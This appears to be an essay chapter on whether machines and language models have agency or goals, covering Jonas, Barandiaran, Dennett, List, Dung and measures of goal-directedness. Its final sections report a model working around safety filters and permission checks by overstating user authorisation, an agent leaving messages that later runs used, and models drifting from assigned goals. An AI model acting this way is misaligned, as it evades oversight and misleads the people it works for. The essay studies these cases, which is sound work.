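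### Three conditions for being an agent

*Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, gives the most influential modern version of Jonas's idea. It sets three conditions for agency: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means a system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because people find it useful to group them, whereas a cell builds its own membrane. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another, and so on without end.

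Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider whether this could mean supplying the energy, but a gliding bird uses the wind's energy and is still acting. They then consider statistical measures of which side influences the other. But someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way, and only the diver is acting. They conclude that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other, and express this in three equations:

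dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they interact. The first two equations are symmetrical, because the agent and the environment each change at a rate that depends on both. The third is asymmetrical, because the agent's own state changes p, one or more of those conditions, during some period T. For example, a diver standing on rock makes a few muscle movements and is then in free fall, where gravity causes almost all of the remaining motion. One weakness, which Barandiaran and colleagues admit, is that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as an ordinary part of the interaction.

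Normativity means that the system can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person, but they aren't attempts at anything. Barandiaran and colleagues judge five cases as follows:

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water passively | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
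| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These verdicts concern particular interactions. The kitten isn't an agent in being warmed, but it is one when it goes looking for its mother.

Barandiaran and colleagues trace all three conditions to one kind of organisation. An agent consists of processes that depend on one another, so that any of them would run down if cut off from the rest. The system is an agent in an interaction if it adjusts that interaction in a way that helps keep some of these processes going. For example, the bacterium's chemistry builds the parts that let it swim, and swimming brings it the sugar its chemistry needs.

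This rules out many things that merely return to a fixed state. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom when someone pushes it, but it doesn't have to do anything to remain a marble. A cell, by contrast, would be dead if it reached equilibrium with its surroundings. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) describes agents as systems in which goals take the place of equilibria.

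### Applying the conditions to language models

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the three conditions to ChatGPT and similar language models and finds that they fail on individuality. People and other machines produce and maintain them, and it is hard even to say whether the individual would be the text passing through the model, the fixed set of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which is unaffected by what it processes.

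The models also fail on normativity. They don't risk falling apart if they answer badly, and their developers chose the measure of error that training reduced. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model can often identify mistakes in its earlier output when asked, but never realises unprompted that it has made them. Its output has the structure of purposeful writing because people with purposes wrote the text it learned from, but on Barandiaran and Almendros's view this doesn't give the model a purpose.

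Barandiaran and Almendros accept that the models partly meet the condition of interactional asymmetry. A bare model does nothing until a prompt arrives, then runs a fixed series of operations to produce the next token, which they compare to rolling downhill. But each new token becomes part of the text that the model processes next. Developers can build on this by letting a model keep notes, divide a job into steps, check its results, use tools such as web browsers and work with other models. In their comparison, a model with these additions can partly reshape the slope as it rolls. They still deny that it is an agent, because it has neither individuality nor norms of its own, and instead call it an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks.

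The point about mistakes is weak evidence. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves mention that developers now often build self-evaluation into models that reason step by step, so these models can check their work without a user asking. Their better argument is that a model checking its own work still uses someone else's standard. Even a model that caught all its errors would therefore fail the condition.

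They are right to grant that these systems partly meet the asymmetry condition, and recent cases make this easier to see. In AISI's July 2026 test, one agent set up accounts and left public messages that agents in later runs found and used. It changed the conditions those agents worked under, much as the diver's jump changes what happens next. The case against agency in such systems therefore rests mostly on the other two conditions.

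### A robot that looks after itself

Even if the hospital robot replaced its own worn wheels and batteries as well as charging itself, on Jonas's view it might still have no needs. If it ran out of power, it would stand in the corridor until someone charged it and then carry on as before, whereas a dog that has starved to death cannot be revived.

But some living things can stop and start again. Dried yeast can sit in a cupboard for months with almost nothing happening inside it, then revive in warm water. Jonas could say that the yeast, once active, has to feed or eventually die, whereas a robot that runs out of power loses only time. Engineers could remove this difference by storing everything the robot has learned in memory that a power failure permanently erases. The robot would still steer exactly as it did before, so it would be strange if changing its memory chip gave it goals it had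 lacked.

A defender of the three conditions could reply that fragility isn't enough, and that the robot's processes would also have to sustain one another. Charging would have to make repairs possible, repairs would have to keep the charging equipment working, and both would have to preserve the control system that directs them. A robot that maintained itself in this way might qualify, even if it were made of metal. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and they don't restrict self-maintaining networks to chemical ones.

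They do require the adjustments to come from the system as a whole, not from a part that follows a fixed rule regardless of the rest. If an engineer programmed the robot to seek the dock whenever its charge fell below 20%, the rule would count as an outside constraint, even though following it kept the robot running. The robot would come closer to qualifying if the charge level at which it sought power depended on the state of its motors, its workload and its repairs.

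Animals don't always meet this requirement either. A reflex can protect an animal while working independently of most of the animal's body, and Barandiaran and colleagues list reflexes among their unsolved problems. If an animal can have goals despite its many fixed mechanisms, a few fixed rules shouldn't disqualify a robot from having goals too.

### Goals that don't help anyone survive

If the robot kept guarding the dock after engineers gave it a power supply that never ran down, that would be evidence that guarding had become an end in itself. But on Jonas's view, the new power supply would make the robot a worse candidate for having goals, because the robot would lose the closest thing it had to a need.

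This reasoning is hard to apply to people, who often pursue things that have nothing to do with survival. They collect stamps, climb mountains and go on hunger strike. A follower of Jonas could reply that a being must have needs before it can have any goals, but can then acquire other goals too. That may be how goals first arose in nature, but it doesn't explain why a machine couldn't have those other goals without having needs first.

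The 2009 definition has trouble with some animals too. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal. The sting doesn't help keep the bee's own processes going, so the definition seems to imply that the bee isn't an agent when it stings. Defenders could reply that the colony is the agent, since the definition allows agents at more than one scale. This reply works better for bees than for a person on hunger strike, who may be acting alone.

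A better reply is that bodies aren't the only things that maintain themselves. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, compare a habit to a riverbed, which guides the water as the water carves it deeper. Similarly, each cigarette strengthens a smoker's habit, even though it harms the smoker's body. Barandiaran and Rama think a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. But when many habits depend on one another, each can help or harm the rest, and together they form an identity that a person's actions can sustain. Stamp collecting might matter to someone in this way because friendships, weekend trips and a sense of who they are have developed around it.

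They also set three requirements for goal-directed behaviour. It must begin in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances or switch to other means while it lasts, and end appropriately. A system may, for example, stop on success or give up when that makes sense, but it may also persist for as long as the goal requires.

Barandiaran and Rama's main example is a mistake that babies make. After finding a toy under cloth A several times, a baby watches someone hide it under cloth B but still reaches for A. They explain the error as a breakdown in coordination between the baby's goals and its ways of reaching and looking, and don't conclude that the baby has no goal. The example is useful for machines because it shows that a clumsy failure isn't enough to rule out a goal.

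The robot at the dock could meet these requirements. It starts blocking the dock when a cleaning machine approaches, might close the corridor door instead if a barrier stood in its way, and could stop once the machine had gone. This wouldn't settle whether it has a network of habits. If the engineers have frozen its control system, blocking the dock can't strengthen any habit there. If it is still learning, they could prevent it from guarding for a month and see whether the rest of its behaviour, such as its routes and charging times, also became disorganised. If so, guarding would be more than an isolated habit.

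This reply makes the theory more believable, but accepting it means giving up Jonas's claim that only living things can have goals. If networks of habits can provide a standard of success, a machine with such networks might have goals too. Barandiaran and colleagues welcome this, and suggest that robot models could explore self-maintaining behaviour without first reproducing metabolism. They object to present machines because hardly anyone has tried to build that kind of organisation. That is a reason to doubt that the hospital robot has it, but not to think that no robot could.

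### Whether the definition excludes machines unfairly

Someone might still suspect that the three conditions exclude machines only because of how they are worded. Wong's *Interrogating artificial agency* describes a common way to study agency, in which researchers pick clear examples of agents, find out how they work inside, and generalise. The result depends on the examples they pick. Philosophers who had healthy adult humans in mind used to hold that action requires language, which would exclude babies and dogs. Similarly, someone who starts with bacteria is likely to conclude that agents need something like metabolism.

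Wong describes the alternative of starting with behaviour, as a field biologist would with an unfamiliar species. Rosenblueth and colleagues did this, deliberately setting aside what was inside the object. This approach avoids building biology into the definition, but makes it harder to tell a system that acts from one that only appears to.

Barandiaran and colleagues reviewed definitions of agency from AI and robotics as well as biology, and found a common idea that an agent does something by itself, in an environment, according to goals or norms. Few people would object to that. More controversially, they then require that the agent itself create the distinction between it and its environment, and that it generate the norms it follows.

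Their argument about observers gives some support to the first of these changes, but not enough. It shows that some things must have boundaries that don't depend on an observer, but not that only self-producing things do. A porter who pushes the hospital robot can feel which parts move together, and an engineer can disconnect parts one at a time to find out which ones the guarding depends on. Barandiaran and colleagues would answer that these tests identify a lump of connected machinery, not an individual. But the tests do identify what does the steering, which may be all a minimal goal requires.

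Part of the disagreement is therefore verbal. When Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are agents, they often specify "autonomous" agency, so someone could agree with them and still hold that some of these systems have minimal agency in Dung's sense. But Jonas's claim that nothing is at stake for a machine goes beyond wording. If he is right, a robot that fails to guard its dock loses nothing, however persistently it tries. That would be an important difference between the robot and a hungry dog, but it would show that the robot has no goals only if a goal must be something whose loss matters to the system pursuing it. The robot's steering gives no reason to think that goals must meet this condition.

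Christian List, unlike Jonas, holds that agency depends on how a system functions and not on what it is made of. If a system has states that work as beliefs and goals, and acts on them, it can be an agent whether it consists of cells, silicon or people. He counts some organised groups, such as companies, as agents.

Barandiaran and Almendros describe a similar position with the example of someone who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella. A language model can make the same inference from the forecast, and although it can't pick up an umbrella, it can tell someone else to take one. They object that such views can be too generous, because not every output is an action. Being blown into a bicycle by the wind, for example, isn't an action in the way that reaching for it is. List can accept that distinction, however, since only the person who reaches for the bicycle is moved by a belief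 and a goal.

List is closer to Barandiaran and colleagues than to Jonas, because both allow agents that aren't alive. A company could count as an agent on either theory, since it pursues policies and will collapse if it stops bringing in money. The theories differ over a machine that pursues an outcome skilfully although nothing it does helps to keep it going, either as a body or as a network of habits. List doesn't take this as a reason to deny that the machine is an agent, but for Barandiaran and colleagues it means that the machine has no standard of its own for success or failure.

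## Whether agency is a fact about a machine or a way of describing it

List and Barandiaran disagree about what something needs to be an agent, but both treat agency as a fact about the machine, regardless of who observes it. If having goals only means that people can predict a machine well by assuming it has them, agency may depend partly on the observer.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

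In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) explained three "stances" that a person could take to predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, the person would use the laws of physics to trace the electricity through the computer's circuits until it printed a move. This would work in principle but take far too long. From the *design stance*, the person would ignore the circuits and follow the program's instructions, assuming that every part does its job. From the *intentional stance*, the person would treat the computer as a player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and would look for the most rational move.

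Each shortcut adds an assumption. A prediction from the design stance fails if a part breaks, and one from the intentional stance also fails if the program plays badly. The same person might take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing it. In 1971, Dennett already thought the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance.

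Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes the intentional stance as a way of predicting behaviour. One works out what a thing ought to believe, given where it is and what it has been able to observe, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. A porter might reason that the hospital robot wants the dock clear and has seen a cleaning machine turn into the corridor, so it will roll across the entrance. The porter needn't know whether the robot sees with a camera or a laser. Dennett calls anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way an *intentional system*, and claims that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being such a system.

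Dennett argues that a thing doesn't count as an agent just because we can explain its behaviour with beliefs and desires. We could say that a lectern keeps still because it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. But we already knew the lectern would keep still and made up the beliefs and desires to fit, so the intentional stance told us nothing new.

Dennett counts a thermostat as a believer, but only as the most minimal case. Its "belief" that the room is too cold is hardly about rooms, since the same device could control the water level in a tank. But suppose engineers gave it a camera for spotting people who shiver, information that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition would make the device harder to move to another job, and make it more reasonable to say that its states are about the heat in this room.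 So although Dennett's definition mentions only prediction, he thinks a system needs a lot of internal structure to have rich and specific beliefs.

### Is agency in the eye of the beholder?

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection about Martians so good at physics that they could predict the behavior of every particle in a human body. They would no more need the intentional stance for us than an engineer needs it for a thermostat. If having beliefs just means being predictable from that stance, it seems we would have beliefs from our own point of view but not from theirs.

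Dennett had invited this objection in 1971 by writing that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. Ten years later he admitted that this wording was misleading. He replied that anyone can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective matter. In his example, Martians might predict every finger movement of a stockbroker phoning in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, yet still miss that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market.

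The hospital robot could illustrate the same point. The robot needs quite different motor commands to roll across the entrance and to close the corridor door, but both actions keep other machines off the dock. Someone who could predict each command but didn't see this shared effect would have missed something about the robot.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains what makes such a pattern real. He describes a picture of 900 dots, printed in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, with some of the dots changed at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Another message might give the rule for the blocks and then list the exceptions. If some message of this kind is shorter than the full list of dots, the pattern is real, whether or not anyone has noticed it. As more dots are changed, the list of exceptions grows until using the rule no longer shortens the message.

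The same test works for behaviour. Suppose the hospital has a list of 1,000 occasions on which something came near the dock, and wants to record whether the robot blocked the way each time. Writing yes or no for each occasion takes 1,000 bits. If "it blocks anything that could use the dock" gives the right answer on all but 20 occasions, the hospital can record that rule and the exceptions instead. Picking out one occasion in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the 20 exceptions take about 200. Even if stating the rule took another 300, the total would be about 500 bits, half as many as before.

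However, this shows only that there is a pattern, not that it is a pattern of goals. A worn sensor that kept sending the robot back to the same spot would also make the record easy to shorten. A description that mentions a goal supports the claim that the robot has one only if it does better than descriptions that don't mention a goal.

Dennett's best example of this uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell with exactly three "on" neighbours will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. That rule is enough to predict everything that happens on the grid. In principle, someone could arrange the cells into a vast computer that plays chess. An observer who realised this could predict the grid's future, with some risk of error, by working out White's best move instead of calculating a few trillion cells through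 a few hundred thousand steps. The description in terms of goals therefore picks out a pattern that isn't described in the rule for single cells, even though nothing about the grid's physics is hidden.

Dennett's view lets observers choose between descriptions that predict a system equally well but make different mistakes. One engineer might say that the robot protects its battery, and another that it protects the dock. If neither description predicted the robot better, Dennett would say that both patterns are real and that no deeper fact makes one of them the robot's true goal. Engineers can usually break such a tie by changing the robot's circumstances, but Dennett is right that nothing guarantees this will always work.

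*Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how far Dennett is committed to the reality of these patterns, and proposes a stricter test. If a pattern is genuine, a short computer program should be able to interpret the physical system faithfully as having it. Someone could read the robot's wheel movements as the moves of a famous chess game, but only by using a table that matched each movement to a chess move separately. Reading them as guarding the dock should take a much shorter program.

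### List's three conditions

List treats successful prediction from the intentional stance as evidence of agency, not as a definition of it. The difference matters when the evidence is misleading. If a technician were secretly steering the hospital robot by remote control, the porters could still predict its movements well by assuming that it wanted to reach the dock. List could say that they had good evidence but were wrong about the robot. A follower of Dennett would have to say that the intentional system was the robot and technician together, which is reasonable but requires looking at more than the accuracy of the porters' predictions.

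List's main subject is free will, for which he sets three conditions:

1. *Intentional agency.* The system acts in pursuit of goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. *Alternative possibilities.* It has more than one course of action open to it.
3. *Causal control.* Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

He thinks the first condition implies the second. Explaining an action by someone's goals means assuming that they had several options, compared them against those goals and chose one.

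The third condition has a precise test. A mental state is the "difference-making cause" of an action if the system wouldn't have performed the action without that state, and would still have performed it in similar circumstances with that state. Suppose the robot would stop blocking the corridor if engineers deleted its target of keeping the dock clear, and would block it in similar circumstances if they left the target in place. The target is then the difference-making cause. The exact electrical state of the robot's chips isn't, because the robot would probably have blocked the corridor even if one voltage had been slightly different.

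### How a deterministic machine could have alternatives

Most computers are deterministic, meaning that their exact state and inputs at one moment determine what they do next. This seems to leave the robot with only one possible action. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Many different physical states fit the description "battery at 40%, cleaning machine approaching, dock to be kept clear". In some of them the robot will go on to park across the entrance, and in others it will close the corridor door. Someone who knew the exact state could tell which would happen, but both actions are possible given only the higher-level description. List argues that this is the kind of possibility that matters for choice, because agents appear only in higher-level descriptions.

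The same reasoning applies to a spinning coin. The description "a coin is spinning in the air" fits many exact states, some leading to heads and others to tails, but the coin doesn't choose how to land. List can agree, since a coin has no goals and controls nothing. But the comparison suggests that many things besides agents have alternatives of this kind, and that agents differ from everything else mainly in meeting the other two conditions.

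Unlike Dennett and Dung, List doesn't count a simple chess computer as a choosing agent. We can describe it as a device that turns each position into a definite next position, and he thinks saying that it also chooses would over-interpret it. He says the same about thermostats. But he would count a machine as an agent if it were so complex that it was practically impossible to explain its behavior without mentioning goals.

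This exclusion fits badly with the rest of his view. What is practically possible depends on who is explaining, so the Martians would reach different verdicts from ours. That would be harmless if the verdicts were only about evidence, since an X-ray can be evidence of a broken bone to a doctor and mean nothing to the patient. But if agency is a fact about how a system works, the chess computer either has states that work as goals or it doesn't, and we can't settle which by finding an easy alternative description. List himself also notes that if nobody can state the rule for the next position without mentioning the score the program tries to maximise, the simpler description may still include the goal.

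### Whether agency comes in degrees

Instead of asking whether a system is an agent, Dung proposes rating it on five dimensions. His dimensions could give the robot at the dock the following profile:

| Dimension | What counts towards it | The robot at the dock |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states and maintaining them; at a higher level, choosing actions by the value of their outcomes | At least minimal, and higher if it works out new ways to keep others off |
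| Autonomy | Acting without a prompt; relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Fairly high if it learned to guard the dock while in service |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without a person's help | High, since it blocks the way itself |
| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over a long period | Low if it only reacts, higher if it charges tonight for tomorrow's round |
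| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and reflecting on its reasons for acting | Probably none |

A profile has the advantage of not forcing a ranking. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, has little efficacy on Dung's account but scores highly on every other dimension. The robot's profile is almost the reverse, and there may be no good way to say which of the two is "more" of an agent overall. Dung agrees with Dennett that minimal goals are objective patterns in behaviour, visible from the intentional stance. But he thinks there is more to agency than this, because systems that are equally predictable from that stance can differ on the other dimensions.

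van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, object that a purely graded view loses an important boundary. They think there is a difference in kind between an agent and a system with some agent-like qualities, partly because people treat the two differently. Someone whose cat likes pushing things off tables stops leaving mugs there. People also rely on machines but trust one another, and deciding that a machine was an agent like us could lead us to give it responsibilities without safeguards.

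They draw the boundary by starting from the idea that some things are "up to" an agent. What is up to an agent depends on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, how it can act, and what its surroundings allow. Its actions then change all three. For example, a cat may learn that a falling mug brings its owner running, and then push more mugs off the table.

This is a useful description of how agents develop, but the argument for a sharp boundary is weaker. People often need a yes-or-no answer about things that vary by degree. Many countries let people vote at 18, although nobody's judgement changes suddenly on their eighteenth birthday. A hospital might likewise need a rule about which robots may work unsupervised, even if the robots on either side of it don't differ sharply.

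The dispute is partly about whether "agent" names a *natural kind*, a category that exists regardless of people's interests. Gold is a standard example, because all gold atoms have 79 protons. "Weed" does not name a natural kind, because a plant is a weed only if someone doesn't want it there. Some people think "agent" is more like "weed". On their view, calling something an agent summarises several facts about it, such as how it processes information, maintains its boundaries and represents itself. The summary works well for people, in whom these features usually go together, but may mislead us about machines, in which they may not. Derek Parfit held a similar view of personal identity: once we know how an earlier and a later person are connected, physically and psychologically, there is no further fact about whether they are the same person.

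If this is right, finding that the robot has a goal gives us little reason to expect other features that accompany goals in people, such as long-term plans or a wish to survive. One reply is that natural selection and reinforcement learning both favour systems that pursue outcomes flexibly, so some features of agency may tend to appear together in machines too. Another is that a category can be useful in science even if its boundaries are blurred, as those of biological species often are. Both replies are reasonable, but they support inferring one feature from another only where there is evidence that the two go together.

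Even if people decide what "agent" means, whether a robot meets the definition is a matter of fact, so agency isn't only a way of talking. Similarly, whether a plant is a weed depends on what gardeners want, but once we know that, there is a fact about whether weeds are growing in the flower bed.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. Roughly, it measures how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. The method has four steps:

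1. Choose the decisions to examine and a goal that might explain them.
2. For each level of success at that goal, work out the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond the goal and how well it does.
3. Find the level that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Compare that prediction with one that treats every action as equally likely.

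The second step gives the measure its name, maximum entropy goal-directedness, since entropy is a measure of randomness. For a single decision, the gain from assuming the goal is:

gain = ln(probability predicted from the goal) − ln(1 / number of possible actions)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. The score is the average gain over what the system does, added up across all its decisions.

Suppose that when a cleaning machine approaches, the robot can go forward, go back, turn away or stay put. If it chose at random, each action would have a probability of 0.25. Only going forward would keep the dock clear, and if we assume that is the robot's goal, the best prediction is that it will go forward with a probability of 0.9. If it does go forward, its action was 3.6 times as probable under the assumed goal as under random choice, so the gain is ln 0.9 − ln 0.25 = ln 3.6, or about 1.28.

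The other three actions share the remaining predicted probability of 0.1 equally, about 0.033 each. If the robot takes one of them, the gain is ln(0.033 / 0.25), or about −2.01. For a robot that goes forward nine times in ten, the average gain is 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.1 × 2.01, or about 0.95. A robot that always went forward would score ln 4, or about 1.39, and one that moved at random would score 0.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The mouse scores 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and 0.69 if it always does. They also tested programs in a small grid world with a cliff and gusts of wind. Programs scored lower the more randomly they moved. Scores for the assigned goal also fell when the researchers enlarged the target area, even though the programs were still acting as well as possible. This makes sense,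 because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

A high score can still be weak evidence of a goal, because the measure compares behaviour with chance, which is easy to beat. A thermostat that always switches the heating correctly would score 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. A robot that kept returning to one spot because of a worn sensor could also score well for the "goal" of being there. Langosco and colleagues' test is more demanding here, because it compares a goal with a fixed rule linking observations to actions. The new measure also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, so a robot that always moved away from the dock could score as highly as one that always moved towards it.

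The score also depends on which goals researchers test. Two goals that call for the same actions get the same score, so it would have been hard to use the measure to distinguish "get the coin" from "go right" in CoinRun's training levels. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the top score if researchers count performing its own actions as a possible goal. If they leave out the outcome a system really pursues, its score may be misleadingly low. The score can also change with the surroundings, so a goal that predicted a robot's actions well in one hospital might predict them poorly in another.

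They also proved that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, its behaviour will look at least as directed at the earlier outcome as at the later one. So if guarding the dock affects deliveries only by keeping the battery charged, the robot will look at least as directed at charge as at deliveries, even if deliveries are its only final goal. To find out whether charge is only a means to deliveries, the engineers would have to separate the two, for example with the power supply that never runs down. The measure needs experiments in any case, because computing it requires trying different ways of behaving in the same surroundings.

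Even a perfect score wouldn't show where a goal came from. A robot that guards the dock because an engineer mistyped a code could move exactly like one that learned to guard it through reward, and would then get the same score. Dretske would say that only the robot that learned could have a goal that wasn't borrowed from people.

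## What the behaviour of language models shows

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to carry out requests, so it would be surprising to find one with a goal that nobody assigned. A single remark shows very little about whether an assistant has such a goal. An assistant that writes letters for a hospital may say that it would rather write poetry, but it learned to write from people, who often say such things and mean them. People can also easily imagine goals that aren't there. In a classic experiment, people who watched triangles and circles move around a screen described a scene of pursuit and fear. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) argues that fluent text has a similar effect, which it calls "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many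 choices.

### Whether a model's choices fit one ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of how the world might be, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed pairs of these to 23 language models, asked each model which of the two it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders, since order can affect the answer.

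One test was to look for circular preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If a model chose at random between the options in each pair, a quarter of all triples would be circular, because two of the eight equally likely combinations of answers form a circle. In the largest models, less than 1% of triples were circular.

Mazeika and colleagues then gave each outcome an average score, μ, and a variance, σ², for how much the model's liking for it wavers:

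P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ²_A + σ²_B))

Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. If A scores one point more than B and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick A about 84% of the time. The larger the model, the better such scores predicted its choices. They also predicted some answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their top-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

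Some of the preferences are hard to trace to anyone's instructions. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted either. Larger models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues think this is probably because the models had learned from much of the same text.

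But a model can rank options consistently without having a goal, just as an estate agent can rank 500 houses by price without wanting to live in any of them.

The ranking of lives also depended on how the researchers asked. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same countries on two scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale that forced it to lean one way, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral middle. In a separate survey of five models' opinions, reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

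GPT-4o's neutral answers might themselves be a product of training, since a developer has good reason to teach a model to say that all lives are equal. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that a model may deny such a preference when asked about it outright. Even so, a tendency that disappears once the model can answer neutrally is unlikely to be a goal. Someone choosing between two identical mugs may nearly always take the one on the right without having any goal of acquiring right-hand mugs. Khan and colleagues reran only one of the *Utility Engineering* results, on one model, so the low rate of circles still stands, although it is less certain what the rankings contain.

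### Which tasks models choose

Anthropic compared 3,600 invented tasks in pairs to find out which ones its model Claude Mythos Preview preferred. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of the results, the best predictors of a model's choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult the tasks were. Mythos Preview's choices tracked difficulty more closely than those of any other model in the comparison. It was also the first to show a statistically significant preference for complex tasks that left it room to explore.

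Anthropic trains its models to be helpful and harmless, so a preference for such work is no sign of a new goal. The preference for difficult tasks is a better candidate, because users rarely care whether a task is hard. But a model with this preference may still do exactly what users ask, just as a hospital porter who enjoys the longest routes may still deliver what the hospital asks for. The preference would start to look like a separate goal if the model steered towards hard work that nobody needed, for example by making simple tasks complicated.

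Anthropic also monitors its own internal use of its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Mythos 5.1, describes cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

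### Agents with nothing to do

The hospital's robot kept guarding its dock after the orders stopped. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) put six language models in a similar position by running them without a task. Each model had three runs of ten rounds. The models could store notes and message a human operator, and whatever a model wrote at the end of one round became its starting point for the next.

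OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 began projects in all six of their runs. One o3 agent started with ant colonies and invented a route-finding method in which simulated ants mark bad paths as well as good ones. It then wrote a program to test the method and found four bugs by reading through the code, which it couldn't run. Anthropic's Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in all three runs, mostly about its own nature. Other agents ran experiments on themselves. One of Google's Gemini agents predicted that it would start its next round by messaging the operator, but it reread its notes first.

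People partly chose the ends that these agents seem to have chosen for themselves. The instructions told each agent that it could do what it wanted, but also called it an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and said that it must choose what to explore. The software restarted each agent as soon as it finished a round, so none could stop. The operator's replies also influenced them. The Gemini agent picked emergence as its first topic after the operator told it that the purpose was to see "what emerges" when an agent is free. One of the Opus agents decided that finitude creates meaning after the operator had mentioned being mortal.

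The instructions don't explain everything, because all six models received the same ones and still behaved differently. Three runs per model is a small sample, but the contrast between GPT-5's projects and Opus 4.1's philosophy suggests that training gave the models different habits. A better test would leave exploration out of the instructions and give the agents an easy way to do nothing. No agent asked for more abilities or tried to continue after its session ended, though an agent that cared about finishing a project might have done so.

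### How firmly models hold a goal

If models can't stick to a goal that someone gives them, they are less likely to be pursuing long-term goals of their own. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how much of its ability a model uses on a task. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of several blocks, with a measuring tool whose readings varied. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could measure a single block, then estimated how tall a tower it could build with that skill. They used this to calculate a score:

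goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full ability − random result)

Suppose randomly chosen pairs of blocks make towers averaging 15 cm, a model using its full ability would average 19 cm, and it actually averages 18 cm. Its score is 3/4.

Most of the eight models didn't use their full ability. All eight measured each block fewer times when measuring was only part of the task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to bring it up to its full ability.

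All eight models are now out of date, but Everitt and colleagues raise a possibility that still matters. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. If so, a model that looks lazy about the user's goal could be pursuing another goal that came from its developer.

Newer models are less easily drawn away from their assigned goals. In Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025), every model drifted from its goal under pressure to pursue a competing one. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in the same share-trading simulation. The models had to maximise profit for 30 rounds while news and messages urged them to cut emissions, and only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, drifted noticeably. But when the other models took over from GPT-4o-mini and were given the record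 of its drift, several that had previously kept to their goal began to drift too. In one version, models put new money into profitable shares but failed to sell the environmental ones they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments.

The drifting models pursued a goal that their instructions ruled out, so its content was new. But they had picked it up from another model's record, as the hospital robot might pick up "Keep the dock clear" from its own shortened notes. They were probably continuing a pattern, and there is little reason to think they cared about emissions.

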